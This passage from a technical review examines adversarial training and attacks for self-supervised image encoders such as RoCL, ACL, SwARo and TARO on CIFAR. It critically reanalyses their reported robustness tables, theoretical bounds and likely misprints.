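In both networks, the encoders trained with negatives did worst. SwAV also did poorly, although it has no negatives. The proposed explanation is that SwAV forces images to spread evenly over its clusters, which has a similar effect to using negatives. The table also fits poorly with the ranking by Çağatan and colleagues, who found MoCoV3 the most robust of seven self-supervised encoders. Published encoders differ in many ways besides their negatives, and the ranking evidently depends on which encoders and attacks a study includes.

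A more direct test is to remove the false negatives and leave the rest of the training unchanged. Gupta and colleagues did this without labels by dropping an image from the negatives once its similarity to the anchor passed a threshold. The threshold started at 0.99, when the encoder's similarities were still unreliable, and fell to 0.7 during training. AutoAttack accuracy at 1/255 rose from 13.7% to 19.3%, closing about half the gap to the encoder trained with labels. This is good evidence that false negatives contribute to fragility.

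Missing labels are not the main cause of the encoders' vulnerability. At 8/255, encoders trained without perturbations scored 0.0% under PGD with or without labels, much as Kim and colleagues had found.

The gains were smaller when Gupta and colleagues added the same filter to methods that already use adversarial training. PGD accuracy at 8/255 rose from 43.6% to 45.9% for RoCL and from 41.2% to 42.5% for ACL. Some of RoCL's 2.3-point gain could come from other differences in training, because its baseline appears to have been copied from earlier work and not measured again. The baseline figures match, to the rounding, those Kim and colleagues had published for a ResNet-50 on clean images and under four PGD attacks. RoCL and ACL also use the contrastive loss both to build the perturbations and to train on them, so the gains do not show that a better-aimed attack was responsible.

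### Attacks that use only the positive

The attack can avoid false negatives by leaving out all the negatives and only moving the anchor away from its positive. Kim and colleagues tried three simpler distance measures in RoCL's attack, all of which work this way. They changed only the attack and still trained the encoder with a contrastive loss that included negatives.

| Loss that the attack raises | Negatives in the attack | Clean | PGD at 8/255 | PGD at 16/255 |
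|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | yes | 83.71 | 40.27 | 9.55 |
| Mean squared error | no | 88.35 | 40.12 | 7.88 |
| Manhattan distance | no | 84.40 | 21.05 | 1.65 |
| Cosine similarity | no | 73.49 | 9.30 | 0.06 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that the contrastive loss is the most effective. But at 8/255 it beats mean squared error by only 0.15 points, and mean squared error is 4.6 points better on clean images, so many users would prefer the mean squared error encoder. This result counts against the claim that an attack needs negatives to produce useful perturbations.

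The contrastive attack may have no chosen target because the pulls toward the negatives partly cancel in the gradient. If the thousand or so negatives in a batch pulled in random directions with equal weights, their average pull would have a length of about 0.03. The push away from a positive with a similarity of 0.9 has a length of 0.44 along the sphere. Real images form groups, so their pulls cancel less completely, but in a large batch the attack may still be mostly a push away from the positive.

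The low score for cosine similarity is harder to explain. For vectors of length 1, squared distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine similarity, so raising one lowers the other, and PGD would take identical steps with either measure. The two rows differ by 31 points, so either the mean squared error attack used vectors that were not scaled to length 1, or something else in the set-up differed. Either way, the choice of distance measure made far more difference than whether the attack included negatives.

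Kim, Ha and colleagues (2022) are much more critical of positive-only attacks in *Effective Targeted Attacks for Adversarial Self-Supervised Learning*, a later paper with the same first author. They compared RoCL and ACL with adversarial versions of BYOL and SimSiam, two methods that learn from positive pairs alone. All four used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with a linear classifier trained on clean images.

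| Method | Negatives in attack and training | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoCL | yes | 78.14 | 42.89 | 27.19 |
| ACL | yes | 79.96 | 39.37 | 35.97 |
| BYOL | no | 72.65 | 16.20 | 0.01 |
| SimSiam | no | 71.78 | 32.28 | 24.41 |

They argue that almost any movement away from the positive raises a positive-only loss, so the perturbed image ends up in an arbitrary place. For a simplified linear model, they also argue that attacks using this loss produce a narrower range of perturbations.

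The explanation is reasonable, but BYOL and SimSiam have no negatives in their training loss either, so the table cannot show that the attack caused their weaker results. RoCL's result with mean squared error suggests that a positive-only attack can work when the training loss keeps its negatives. SimSiam also trails RoCL by more than ten points under PGD but by less than three under AutoAttack. The BYOL result is particularly weak evidence because Kim, Ha and colleagues had to write their own version, which scored below the published one. They suspect this is because the original used a much larger network and 40 attack steps instead of 10.

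They also plotted representations of clean and perturbed images from three CIFAR-10 classes. Images perturbed by an untargeted attack stayed close to the clean ones and far from the class boundaries, as expected if the attack wastes its budget. But they had already adversarially trained this encoder with their own targeted method. When Kim and colleagues made a similar plot for an undefended SimCLR encoder, the instance-level attack moved the representations far from where they started. Part of the difference may be that a robust encoder is harder to attack. Both plots also compress many dimensions into two, which can distort distances.

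### What theory offers the untargeted attack

There is also a theoretical argument that no target is necessary. Adversarial training tries to lower the highest contrastive loss that any perturbation within the budget can cause, including every perturbation a targeted attack could find. If this worst-case loss became small, and if a small worst-case loss guaranteed a robust downstream classifier, choosing a target would add nothing.

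Tran, Tran and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Bounds for Robust Contrastive Learning*, prove a guarantee of this kind. In simplified notation, one of their results is

$$L_{\text{down}} \le \sqrt{\max_{a}\Big\{L_{\text{con}}(a) + \big(\tfrac{1}{\tau} + e^{1/\tau}\big)\,D(a)\Big\} + A}$$

L_down is the loss of the best linear classifier on attacked images, measured as the average square root of its cross-entropy. The maximum is over all attacks a within the perturbation budget. L_con(a) is the contrastive loss when a perturbs the positive, and A is a correction that depends on the number of negatives. D(a) measures how much the distribution of representations of perturbed images differs from that of clean images. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 2 if they do not overlap.

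The bound supports raising the contrastive loss, but this loss is not enough, because D(a) has to be small as well. At τ = 0.5, D(a) is multiplied by 9.4. With ten equally common classes, a classifier that ignores the image and gives every class the same probability has an L_down of 1.52. Even if all the other terms were zero, the bound would exceed this value once D(a) passed about 0.25. At τ = 0.1, the factor is above 22,000. The inequality shows which quantities matter, but it is unlikely to give a useful number for a real encoder.

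A bigger difficulty is that the proof assumes the anchor and its positive are two images drawn independently from the same class, whereas in practice they are two views of one photograph. Under this assumption, moving away from the positive means moving away from the class, but an attack without labels cannot be sure of doing that. The proof also takes the maximum over all perturbations, while PGD searches for it in only a few steps.

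Tran and colleagues built a training method from the bound. It adds a second network, trained to distinguish perturbed representations from clean ones, as a stand-in for D(a). It also uses sharpness-aware minimisation, which favours weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly. On CIFAR-10 the full method scored 85.08% on clean images and 41.69% under PGD. An encoder trained on only the clean and adversarial contrastive losses scored 84.44% and 40.91%. So the untargeted attack and the ordinary clean loss account for nearly all of the result, and the term added from the theory contributes less than a point.

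Zou and Liu (2023), in *Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, deal with false negatives explicitly. Their simplest result has one negative per anchor and concerns the average loss under attack over tasks that ask a classifier to tell two classes apart:

$$L_{\text{down}} \le \frac{1}{1-c}\,\big(L_{\text{con}} - c\,\ell(0)\big) + \text{error}$$

Here L_con is the worst-case contrastive loss, and c is the chance that the negative belongs to the anchor's class. The quantity ℓ(0) is the loss when the anchor is equally similar to the positive and the negative, which is 1 for the paper's two example loss functions. The error term shrinks as the training set grows. With ten equally common classes, c is 0.1, so a contrastive loss of 0.5 guarantees a later loss of at most 0.44 plus the error. The subtraction removes the unavoidable loss caused by false negatives.

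On this account, false negatives do little damage when there are many classes. But the bound takes the encoder's contrastive loss as given and does not account for how much harder false negatives make it to reach a low loss. Zou and Liu also draw positives independently from the anchor's class and assume a convex, bounded loss. To control the error term for neural networks, they limit the size of the weights in every layer.

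They then replace the single positive with the average of several images from the anchor's class, and the single negative with the average of several images from another randomly drawn class. The attack moves the anchor away from the first average and towards the second, and the bound becomes tighter. In experiments with a small three-layer network on CIFAR-10, averaging over more images gave higher accuracy under attack. Without labels, computing these averages requires another way to tell which images belong together, such as clustering.

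## Steering the attack with cluster pseudo-labels

In SwARo (Swapping Assignments for Robust contrastive learning), Wahed and colleagues cluster the images and use the clusters to decide whether a perturbation should move an image towards another image or away from it. They report "consistent improvements over state-of-the-art baselines", but in their tables SwARo's encoder is less accurate than RoCL's and ACL's under PGD, though more accurate than both on clean images.

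### How SwARo builds a perturbation

SwARo spends its first 100 epochs on ordinary instance-level attacks, because clusters computed from an untrained encoder would mean little. After that it works as follows:

1. Run k-means on the encoder's representations of the training images. K-means places K centres among the representations, and the number of the centre nearest to an image becomes that image's pseudo-label.
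2. Augment each image in the batch twice, giving a first view and a second view.
3. Shuffle the second views, so that each first view gets a partner, usually from a different image.
4. Give each pair a sign β, which is +1 if the two images have the same pseudo-label and −1 if they do not.
5. Perturb the first view with seven PGD steps, treating the partner as its positive. The steps raise the contrastive loss if β is +1 and lower it if β is −1.
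6. Put the second views back in their original order, and train the encoder to match each perturbed first view with the second view of the same image.

The update in step 5 is

$$\delta_i^{t+1} = \Pi\big(\delta_i^{t} + \alpha\,\beta_i\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{\delta_i} L_{\text{con}}(v_i+\delta_i^{t};\,v'_{\sigma(i)}))\big)$$

where v_i is the first view of image i, δ_i is its perturbation, α is the step size, and σ(i) is the image that supplies the partner. Apart from the sign β and the shuffled partner, this is RoCL's update.

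The shuffle sets the target at random, so the same photograph gets a different target almost every time it appears. The cluster pseudo-labels only determine whether the attack moves towards the target or away from it.

The step size is 1/255, so seven steps can change a pixel value by at most 7/255. An attack that starts from the unperturbed view therefore never reaches the full budget of 8/255. RoCL's steps are nearly twice as large.

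SwARo's training loss also differs from RoCL's. It compares the perturbed view with one clean view, while RoCL's main term has a clean anchor with two positives. For implementing this loss, SwARo's text is more reliable than its pseudocode, which repeats the matched pair in every term of the denominator and, taken literally, would make the loss a constant.

### A batch of four images

Suppose a batch has four images from clusters A, A, B and C, and the shuffle pairs image 1 with image 2, 2 with 3, 3 with 4, and 4 with 1.

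| First view of | Partner is the second view of | Sign | The attack moves the first view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 (cluster A) | Image 2 (cluster A) | +1 | away from image 2 |
| Image 2 (cluster A) | Image 3 (cluster B) | −1 | towards image 3 |
| Image 3 (cluster B) | Image 4 (cluster C) | −1 | towards image 4 |
| Image 4 (cluster C) | Image 1 (cluster A) | −1 | towards image 1 |

Training then restores the original pairs. The encoder learns, for example, that a version of image 2 pushed towards image 3 still shows image 2.

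The gradient of the contrastive loss points away from the positive and towards the other views in the batch. Here the partner has taken the positive's place, so the anchor's own second view becomes one of the negatives. Take image 2 as the anchor, and suppose its similarity is 0.9 to its own second view, 0.6 to both views of image 1, 0.2 to both views of image 3 and 0 to both views of image 4. At τ = 0.5, with a sign of −1, the attack follows the sign of

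$$0.92\,\nabla s_{\text{partner}} - 0.34\,\nabla s_{\text{own}} - 0.38\,\nabla s_{\text{image 1}} - 0.08\,\nabla s_{\text{image 3, first view}} - 0.11\,\nabla s_{\text{image 4}}$$

where the terms for images 1 and 4 each use the average over two views. This closely resembles a targeted attack on a classifier. It moves the anchor strongly towards one chosen wrong answer and away from everything else, including the right answer.

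A sign of +1 has a stranger effect. Suppose image 1 has matching similarities: 0.9 to its own second view, 0.6 to the views of image 2, 0.2 to those of image 3 and 0 to those of image 4. Its attack follows the sign of

$$-0.81\,\nabla s_{\text{partner}} + 0.34\,\nabla s_{\text{own}} + 0.19\,\nabla s_{\text{image 2, first view}} + 0.17\,\nabla s_{\text{image 3}} + 0.11\,\nabla s_{\text{image 4}}$$

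The term for the anchor's own second view is now positive, so it pulls the anchor towards its correct match. The net effect is uncertain, because the partner probably lies in a similar direction and moving away from it may cancel that pull. The instance-level attack, by contrast, always pushes the anchor away from its own second view. The two attacks coincide only if the shuffle leaves an image with its own second view.

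### What the pseudo-labels contribute

With ten equal clusters, about 90% of random image pairs fall into different clusters and get a sign of −1. For CIFAR-10, however, Wahed and colleagues used 1,000 clusters, which hold 50 images each on average. If the clusters are about equal in size, only about one random pair in a thousand shares a cluster, which is about one pair in every four batches of 256. The shuffle also leaves an average of one image per batch paired with its own second view. Nearly all the other perturbations move an image towards a randomly chosen one.

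Clusters of 50 images do little to keep the attack from aiming at images of the anchor's own class, which is the purpose of the pseudo-labels. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class. Even if every cluster contained a single class, a cluster of 50 would identify only 49 of the other 4,999 images in the anchor's class. The remaining 4,950 would still count as valid targets, so about one target in ten would belong to the anchor's class, almost the same as without clusters.

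Using larger clusters could identify more of these images. The table shows four of the nine values of K that Wahed and colleagues tried. The third column is an upper limit that assumes equally sized clusters, each with images from only one class.

| Clusters | Images per cluster | Same-class images the clusters could identify | Clean | PGD at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2,000 | 40% | 87.61 | 37.34 |
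| 100 | 500 | 10% | 87.42 | 37.36 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 1% | 87.38 | 37.33 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 0.1% | 87.48 | 38.17 |

Across all nine values of K, clean accuracy stayed between 87.12% and 87.79% and PGD accuracy between 36.98% and 38.17%. Wahed and colleagues conclude that SwARo is robust to the choice of K, but the results could also mean that the pseudo-labels have almost no effect. The best PGD accuracy came from 10,000 clusters, where almost every pair gets −1 and the method is close to aiming at random images. A run with every sign set to −1 and no clustering would test this directly, but the paper does not include one.

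### SwARo against RoCL and ACL

All three encoders in this comparison are ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, and the linear classifiers learned from clean images.

| Attack and budget | RoCL | ACL | SwARo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 83.71 | 80.91 | 87.38 |
| PGD, 8/255 | 40.27 | 41.39 | 37.33 |
| PGD, 16/255 | 9.55 | 12.95 | 9.13 |
| l2, 0.25 | 66.39 | 75.00 | 59.69 |
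| l2, 0.5 | 63.82 | 75.45 | 59.10 |
| l1, 7.84 | 79.21 | 79.32 | 84.06 |
| l1, 12 | 76.17 | 79.30 | 83.69 |

SwARo has the highest accuracy on clean images and under the l1 attacks, and the lowest in the other four rows. RoCL leads it by almost seven points at an l2 budget of 0.25, though Wahed and colleagues describe the two methods' l-infinity and l2 results as comparable. Training the linear classifier on adversarial images widens the PGD gap, to 41.58% for SwARo against 47.69% for RoCL. Wahed and colleagues attribute ACL's lead to its extra batch-normalisation parameters and its balance of clean and adversarial losses.

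The RoCL figures are the ones Kim and colleagues published. SwARo trained for twice as long, 2,000 epochs, with batches half the size. After 1,000 epochs, its accuracy was 84.43% on clean images, less than one point above RoCL's, and 33.03% under PGD, seven points below. This comparison may be slightly unfair to SwARo, because the learning rate in a 2,000-epoch run has probably not finished falling by the halfway point. Still, much of SwARo's advantage on clean images appeared only in the second half of training. At the reported 5 hours and 20 minutes per 100 epochs on two V100 graphics cards, the full run takes about 107 hours.

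High clean accuracy does not require pseudo-labels. The mean squared error version of RoCL, whose attack has no target, reaches 88.35% clean accuracy and 40.12% PGD accuracy, both higher than SwARo's.

On CIFAR-100, SwARo used 5,000 clusters. Wahed and colleagues appear to have trained and tested RoCL themselves for this comparison, because their RoCL figures differ from those Kim and colleagues published.

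| Attack and budget | ACL | RoCL | SwARo | RoCL, from Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 42.03 | 50.04 | 55.12 | 56.13 |
| PGD, 8/255 | 22.97 | 20.26 | 20.19 | 19.31 |
| PGD, 16/255 | 9.53 | 5.93 | 5.96 | 4.30 |
| l2, 0.25 | 38.37 | 36.16 | 36.37 | 38.65 |
| l2, 0.5 | 38.67 | 36.09 | 36.11 | 35.94 |
| l1, 7.84 | 40.92 | 52.44 | 52.44 | 50.21 |
| l1, 12 | 40.88 | 52.08 | 52.18 | 46.67 |

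On CIFAR-100, SwARo and the retrained RoCL are within about 0.2 points of each other under all six attacks, so SwARo no longer has the l1 advantage it had on CIFAR-10. Only clean accuracy differs, by five points, and RoCL's clean figure looks wrong. It is 2.4 points below the same encoder's accuracy under an l1 attack, and an attack should not make a classifier more accurate. A misprint or a mismatched run could explain this. If the correct figure is close to the published 56.13%, SwARo has no advantage on CIFAR-100.

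Wahed and colleagues also tested whether an encoder trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 works on the other dataset. SwARo reached 75.52% clean accuracy when moved from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, compared with 73.93% for RoCL and 70.08% for ACL. In the opposite direction, the clean accuracies were 46.01%, 45.84% and 42.29%, respectively. Clean accuracy doesn't measure whether robustness transfers. Kim and colleagues had measured robustness after transfer for RoCL, whose accuracy under attack was 18.62% on CIFAR-10 and 15.33% on CIFAR-100.

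### Changing the share of steered batches

SwARo and the published RoCL encoder differ in attack, training loss, batch size and length of training, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the attack. A better test in the same paper varies only how often training uses the steered attack, giving each batch SwARo's attack with probability p and RoCL's attack otherwise.

| Share of batches steered | Clean | PGD 8/255 | l2, 0.25 | l2, 0.5 | l1, 7.84 | l1, 12 |
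|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 84.11 | 39.58 | 73.80 | 72.51 | 82.31 | 82.25 |
| 25% | 84.11 | 37.93 | 73.09 | 70.36 | 82.04 | 81.92 |
| 50% | 85.78 | 38.37 | 68.78 | 67.76 | 83.30 | 82.70 |
| 75% | 87.38 | 37.33 | 59.69 | 59.10 | 84.06 | 83.69 |
| 90% | 89.13 | 35.95 | 42.02 | 47.86 | 84.98 | 84.36 |

The 75% row is identical to SwARo's headline result, and the appendix confirms that p was 0.75. The encoder reported as SwARo was therefore trained with both pseudo-targeted and untargeted attacks. Even after the first 100 epochs, a quarter of its batches used the untargeted attack, which SwARo is supposed to improve on.

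As the share increases from 10% to 90%, clean accuracy rises by five points, PGD accuracy falls by 3.6, and accuracy at an l2 budget of 0.25 falls by almost 32. Accuracy at that l2 budget falls at every step, while PGD accuracy fluctuates slightly. In this experiment, more steering makes the encoder less robust to both kinds of attack.

There is no run with 0% or 100% steering. Without a 0% run, we can't directly check whether steering explains why the 10% encoder beats the published RoCL by seven points at an l2 budget of 0.25. Longer training or a different test attack is a more likely explanation, since l2 accuracy only falls as steering increases and a 0% run would probably have done at least as well.

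The steered perturbations may be weaker training examples. After the pairs return to their original order, the training loss measures how well the perturbed view matches its own second view. An instance-level attack directly raises this kind of loss. SwARo's attack is optimized to make the view resemble a random partner, which raises the training loss only as a side effect. After seven short steps, the training loss may be well below the maximum possible within the perturbation budget.

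Training on weaker perturbations would explain why clean accuracy rises while PGD accuracy falls. SimCLR, which trains on no perturbations, is the extreme case. Measuring how much each attack raises the training loss on the same encoder would test this explanation, but Wahed and colleagues don't report those figures.

The SwARo paper suggests instead that mixing the attacks lets a user balance clean accuracy against robustness. This describes the table fairly, but changing the training budget can also shift that balance. To show that steering is useful, SwARo would need higher PGD accuracy than untargeted training at the same clean accuracy.

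### BIM, FGSM and Jitter

The best evidence for SwARo comes from tests on CIFAR-10 with three attacks, FGSM, BIM and Jitter, all with a budget of 8/255. BIM, the Basic Iterative Method, is PGD without the random starting point. *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (2021) introduced Jitter, which adds noise during the search so that an untargeted attack reaches a wider variety of wrong classes.

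| Attack | RoCL | ACL | SwARo |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIM, untargeted | 37.07 | 42.35 | 45.78 |
| BIM, targeted | 62.92 | 65.74 | 68.70 |
| FGSM, untargeted | 57.27 | 49.95 | 61.34 |
| FGSM, targeted | 67.06 | 63.02 | 67.83 |
| Jitter, untargeted | 45.41 | 54.24 | 57.75 |
| Jitter, targeted | 63.67 | 61.55 | 72.57 |

SwARo has the highest accuracy in every row. Its lead over the next best method is larger for targeted attacks than for untargeted ones only with Jitter, where it grows from 3.5 points to 8.9. The lead shrinks from 3.4 to 3.0 with BIM and from 4.1 to 0.8 with FGSM. These results don't consistently show that training against steered attacks gives special protection against targeted ones.

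The untargeted BIM figures are hard to reconcile with the PGD results. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, describes BIM as nearly identical to PGD apart from the random start, and advises against counting the two as separate evidence. Yet SwARo scores 45.78% under untargeted BIM and 37.33% under PGD with the same budget. It ranks first of the three methods under BIM but last under PGD.

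The most likely explanation is that the BIM test used fewer or shorter steps, or a different version of the encoder. The appendix gives the step size and number of steps for the attacks used in training, but not for those used in testing. PGD's random start could also matter, because BIM always starts at the unperturbed image and could get stuck if the gradient there points in an unhelpful direction. But it would be surprising for this to cause a difference of more than eight points with an encoder whose gradients are otherwise informative.

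The Jitter result is also doubtful. Jitter is meant to strengthen attacks, but SwARo keeps 57.75% accuracy under untargeted Jitter, 20 points more than under PGD. *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* found that Jitter explores directions that look unpromising near the clean image and help only close to the final perturbation. Jitter might therefore perform especially badly with too few steps.

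An attacker can choose any method, so the best available estimate of an encoder's robustness at a given budget is its lowest measured accuracy. Across PGD and the untargeted attacks in this table, the lowest accuracies at 8/255 are 37.07% for RoCL, 37.33% for SwARo and 41.39% for ACL. SwARo roughly ties with RoCL, although RoCL's figure probably comes from a retrained encoder and not the published one. Even these figures may be too high. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends counting an image as safe only if it survives every attack, which would lower all three.

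### Perturbations transferred from other models

In a black-box transfer test, the attacker builds perturbations against one model and applies them to another. Wahed and colleagues used two supervised classifiers as sources, one trained with ordinary adversarial training and one with TRADES. These are the accuracies at 8/255, with each encoder's clean accuracy from the main comparison.

| Encoder under attack | Clean | Perturbations from adversarial training | Perturbations from TRADES |
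|---|---|---|---|
| RoCL | 83.71 | 82.03 | 71.39 |
| ACL | 80.91 | 80.28 | 69.62 |
| SwARo | 87.38 | 84.99 | 74.38 |

Wahed and colleagues conclude that SwARo defends better against both sources, but it keeps the highest accuracy only because it started higher. The TRADES perturbations lowered SwARo's accuracy by 13.0 points, RoCL's by 12.3 and ACL's by 11.3. At 16/255, SwARo falls slightly behind the other two under the TRADES perturbations, with 45.40% against 45.56% for ACL and 46.09% for RoCL.

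The adversarially trained classifier's results in this test are odd. Its perturbations lower the accuracy of the three encoders by only 0.6 to 2.4 points, while its own accuracy falls to 41.67% under perturbations from TRADES, 43.06% under those from RoCL and 43.53% under those from SwARo. All three figures are below the 44.50% listed for it under a direct PGD attack, even though an attacker with full access to a model should do more damage than one without. Kim and colleagues had earlier run some of the same tests and got very different results. Their adversarially trained classifier kept 77.48% accuracy under TRADES perturbations, and its own perturbations lowered RoCL's accuracy to 66.76%.

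In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) list black-box attacks beating direct ones as a sign of masked gradients. A model with masked gradients resists attack only because its gradients do not lead to the perturbations that would fool it. But they also examined this form of adversarial training and concluded that it does not mask gradients. A simpler explanation is that the classifier in this test was poorly trained or received its images in the wrong format. It would then make many mistakes whatever the perturbation, and perturbations built against it would do little harm to other models. Either way, we can learn little about SwARo from the column for adversarial training.

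Neither SwARo nor RoCL is clearly the stronger source of attacks, though Wahed and colleagues also argue that SwARo is stronger at 8/255. At that size, SwARo's perturbations lower RoCL's accuracy to 61.41%, while RoCL's lower SwARo's only to 64.27%. But SwARo started with higher accuracy, and it loses about 23 points to RoCL's 22. At 16/255 the order reverses, with RoCL at 28.86% and SwARo at 25.61%. ACL offers a fairer comparison because both sources attack the same encoder. Its accuracy at 8/255 is 63.06% under SwARo's perturbations and 63.53% under RoCL's. At 16/255, the figures are 33.33% and 32.48%.

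### Larger budgets that do no extra damage

Any perturbation allowed at an l2 budget of 0.25 is also allowed at 0.5, so an encoder's true accuracy cannot rise when the budget grows. In the experiment on steered batches, the 90% encoder's measured accuracy rises from 42.02% at 0.25 to 47.86% at 0.5, so the attack at 0.5 must have missed perturbations that the attack at 0.25 found. In the nine runs with different numbers of clusters, l2 accuracy also rises with the budget eight times, by up to 3.5 points.

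SwARo's accuracy under the l1 attack also barely changes with the budget, falling from 84.06% to 83.69% when the budget rises from 7.84 to 12. After 200 epochs of training, the encoder was slightly more accurate under the smaller l1 attack (78.14%) than on clean images (78.03%). The SwAV encoder, trained without perturbations, scores between 35.53% and 35.54% under all four l1 and l2 attacks.

The l1 attack must be weak, judging by the l2 results. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values, so a perturbation's l1 size is at most √3,072, or about 55.4, times its l2 size. An l1 budget of 12 therefore allows every perturbation with an l2 size of up to 12 / 55.4 = 0.217. A good l1 attack at that budget should do at least as much damage as a good l2 attack at 0.217, and probably almost as much as one at 0.25. But SwARo keeps 83.69% under the l1 attack and only 59.69% under the l2 attack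 at 0.25. For the 90% encoder, the figures are 84.36% and 42.02%.

SwARo's apparent strength against l1 attacks therefore mostly reflects its clean accuracy, because the attack used changes few predictions. This also explains why the l1 figures rise with the share of steered batches while the l2 figures fall. The published RoCL encoder has the same problem, scoring almost ten points higher at an l1 budget of 12 than at an l2 budget of 0.25.

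Athalye and colleagues count it as a sign of masked gradients when a larger budget does not make an attack more successful. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* says that if success falls as the budget grows, the attack is probably flawed. For SwARo, a flawed attack seems more likely than masked gradients. Doubling the l-infinity budget lowers its accuracy from 37.33% to 9.13%, and PGD does far more damage than the single-step FGSM, so SwARo's gradients are informative enough for an iterative attack to use.

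RoCL's results on CIFAR-100 also suggest a problem with the test. When Kim and colleagues raised the l1 budget from 7.84 to 12, RoCL's accuracy fell by 3.5 points, and when they raised the l2 budget from 0.25 to 0.5, it fell by 2.7. When Wahed and colleagues tested the same method, accuracy fell by only 0.4 and 0.1 points. An attack whose steps are too short or too few to reach the edge of the larger budget would produce such small falls.

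Doubling the number of attack steps is a simple check. Kim and colleagues raised the number of PGD steps against RoCL from 20 to 40 and then to 100, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 40.27% to 39.80% and then to 39.74%. Wahed and colleagues report neither this kind of check nor an AutoAttack result for SwARo.

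## Aiming at one selected image

SwARo takes its targets from a random shuffle, whereas TARO (Targeted Attack Robust Self-Supervised Learning) searches the batch for a suitable image and always moves the perturbed view towards it. Kim, Ha and colleagues first described TARO in 2022 in *Targeted Adversarial Self-Supervised Learning*, which NeurIPS published in 2023 as *Effective Targeted Attacks for Adversarial Self-Supervised Learning*. TARO needs no clusters, and choosing the targets adds less than 5% to the training time. Its largest gains come with SimSiam and BYOL, which use no negative pairs.

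### SimSiam and BYOL

In SimSiam, which Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, introduced, two views of an image pass through the same encoder and projector, giving vectors z₁ and z₂. A small extra network, the predictor h, turns z₁ into p₁ = h(z₁), and training lowers

$$D(p_1, z_2) = -\frac{p_1 \cdot z_2}{\|p_1\|\,\|z_2\|}$$

averaged with the same quantity for the views swapped. Nothing in this loss pushes different images apart, so the network could reach the minimum of −1 by giving every image the same vector. SimSiam prevents this with a stop-gradient, which treats z₂ as a constant when computing the weight update. When Chen and He removed it, linear evaluation accuracy on ImageNet fell from 67.7% to 0.1%, the level of random guessing.

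BYOL, introduced slightly earlier in *Bootstrap your own latent* (2020), trains an "online" network to predict a "target" network's output for the other view. The target network, which is unrelated to the target of an attack, has weights that are a moving average of the online network's. Chen and He describe SimSiam as BYOL without this second, slowly changing network.

Training an encoder without negatives does not make it robust. Çağatan and colleagues attacked an ordinary BYOL encoder on ImageNet with five versions of PGD, and its accuracy ranged from 0.50% to 39.82%. Under the gradient-free Square Attack, its accuracy was 2.62%.

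The simplest way to train SimSiam adversarially is to perturb one view to reduce its similarity to the other. This attack may start in a poor direction. For two unit vectors with similarity s, the gradient component along the sphere has length √(1 − s²), which is 0.14 at a similarity of 0.99 and 0.98 at 0.2. PGD ignores this length, but when the two views almost coincide, small differences between them, such as in cropping, determine the attack's direction. A target elsewhere on the sphere provides a clear direction from the first step.

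### Scoring the candidates

For each view, TARO scores the images in the other augmented copy of the batch and picks the one with the highest score. The score has two parts:

$$S(x,x') = \frac{e\cdot e'}{\|e\|\,\|e'\|} + \frac{p'}{\tau}\log\frac{p'}{\tau}$$

e and e′ are the encoder's representations of the anchor x and the candidate x′, and p′ is the predictor's output for the candidate. RoCL and ACL have no predictor, so for them p′ is the projector's output. The first part favours candidates that resemble the anchor. To avoid selecting the anchor's own positive, Kim, Ha and colleagues set its similarity to −1. They also scale each part by its Euclidean length before adding the two.

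The second part is meant to favour candidates that are ambiguous to the encoder. It treats the entries of p′ as scores for imaginary classes and measures how evenly they are spread. The formula needs two corrections to do this. The entries of p′ can be negative, so they need a softmax before the logarithm. The entropy of a probability vector is −Σ p log p, but the printed term has no minus sign.

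The sign determines which images are selected. Suppose one candidate has probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and another has (0.5, 0.5). Their entropies are 0.33 and 0.69, so the second is more ambiguous. Without the minus sign, the scores are −0.33 and −0.69, and the first scores higher. But Kim, Ha and colleagues write that they want high-entropy targets near decision boundaries, and in the description that accompanies their code they call the target the "most confusing yet similar" example. The formula therefore seems to have a misprint. If the code that produced the results has the same sign, TARO favours confident images.

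### Moving towards the target

With SimSiam, the attack on a view v with target view u is

$$\delta^{t+1} = \Pi\big(\delta^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{\delta}\,\mathrm{sim}(p(v+\delta^{t}),\, z(u)))\big)$$

where p and z are the predictor's and projector's outputs. The update takes ten steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255. TARO perturbs both views of each image this way, then trains the encoder on three matches: the first clean view with its perturbed version, the two perturbed views with each other, and the second perturbed view with the first clean view.

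RoCL's attack already contains negatives, and TARO leaves them in place. It removes the positive from the contrastive loss and adds the similarity to the target:

$$L_{\text{attack}} = \log\sum_{n} e^{\mathrm{sim}(z_v,z_n)/\tau} + \mathrm{sim}(z_v,z_u)$$

Kim, Ha and colleagues write the first term as the contrastive loss with an empty set of positives. Taken literally, that would require the logarithm of zero, so the formula here keeps only the part that contains the negatives. The second term of their published equation for the whole attack mistakenly uses the anchor's own second view instead of the target, which would pull each image towards its correct match. The surrounding text and the pseudocode both use the target.

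The change removes RoCL's push away from the positive. Take the earlier batch in which the anchor is a cat with a similarity of 0.9 to its positive, 0.6 to another cat, 0.3 to a dog and −0.2 to a lorry. If similarity decides the target, TARO picks the other cat. At τ = 0.5 the attack then follows the sign of

$$1.07\,\nabla s_{\text{other cat}} + 0.31\,\nabla s_{\text{dog}} + 0.12\,\nabla s_{\text{lorry}}$$

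RoCL's attack gave the other cat a weight of 0.28 and the positive a weight of −0.49. The new attack moves away from the positive only indirectly, by moving toward other images, and it puts most of its weight on a false negative. False negatives are common in CIFAR-10 batches, so this could happen often.

### Two theorems about the size of the perturbation

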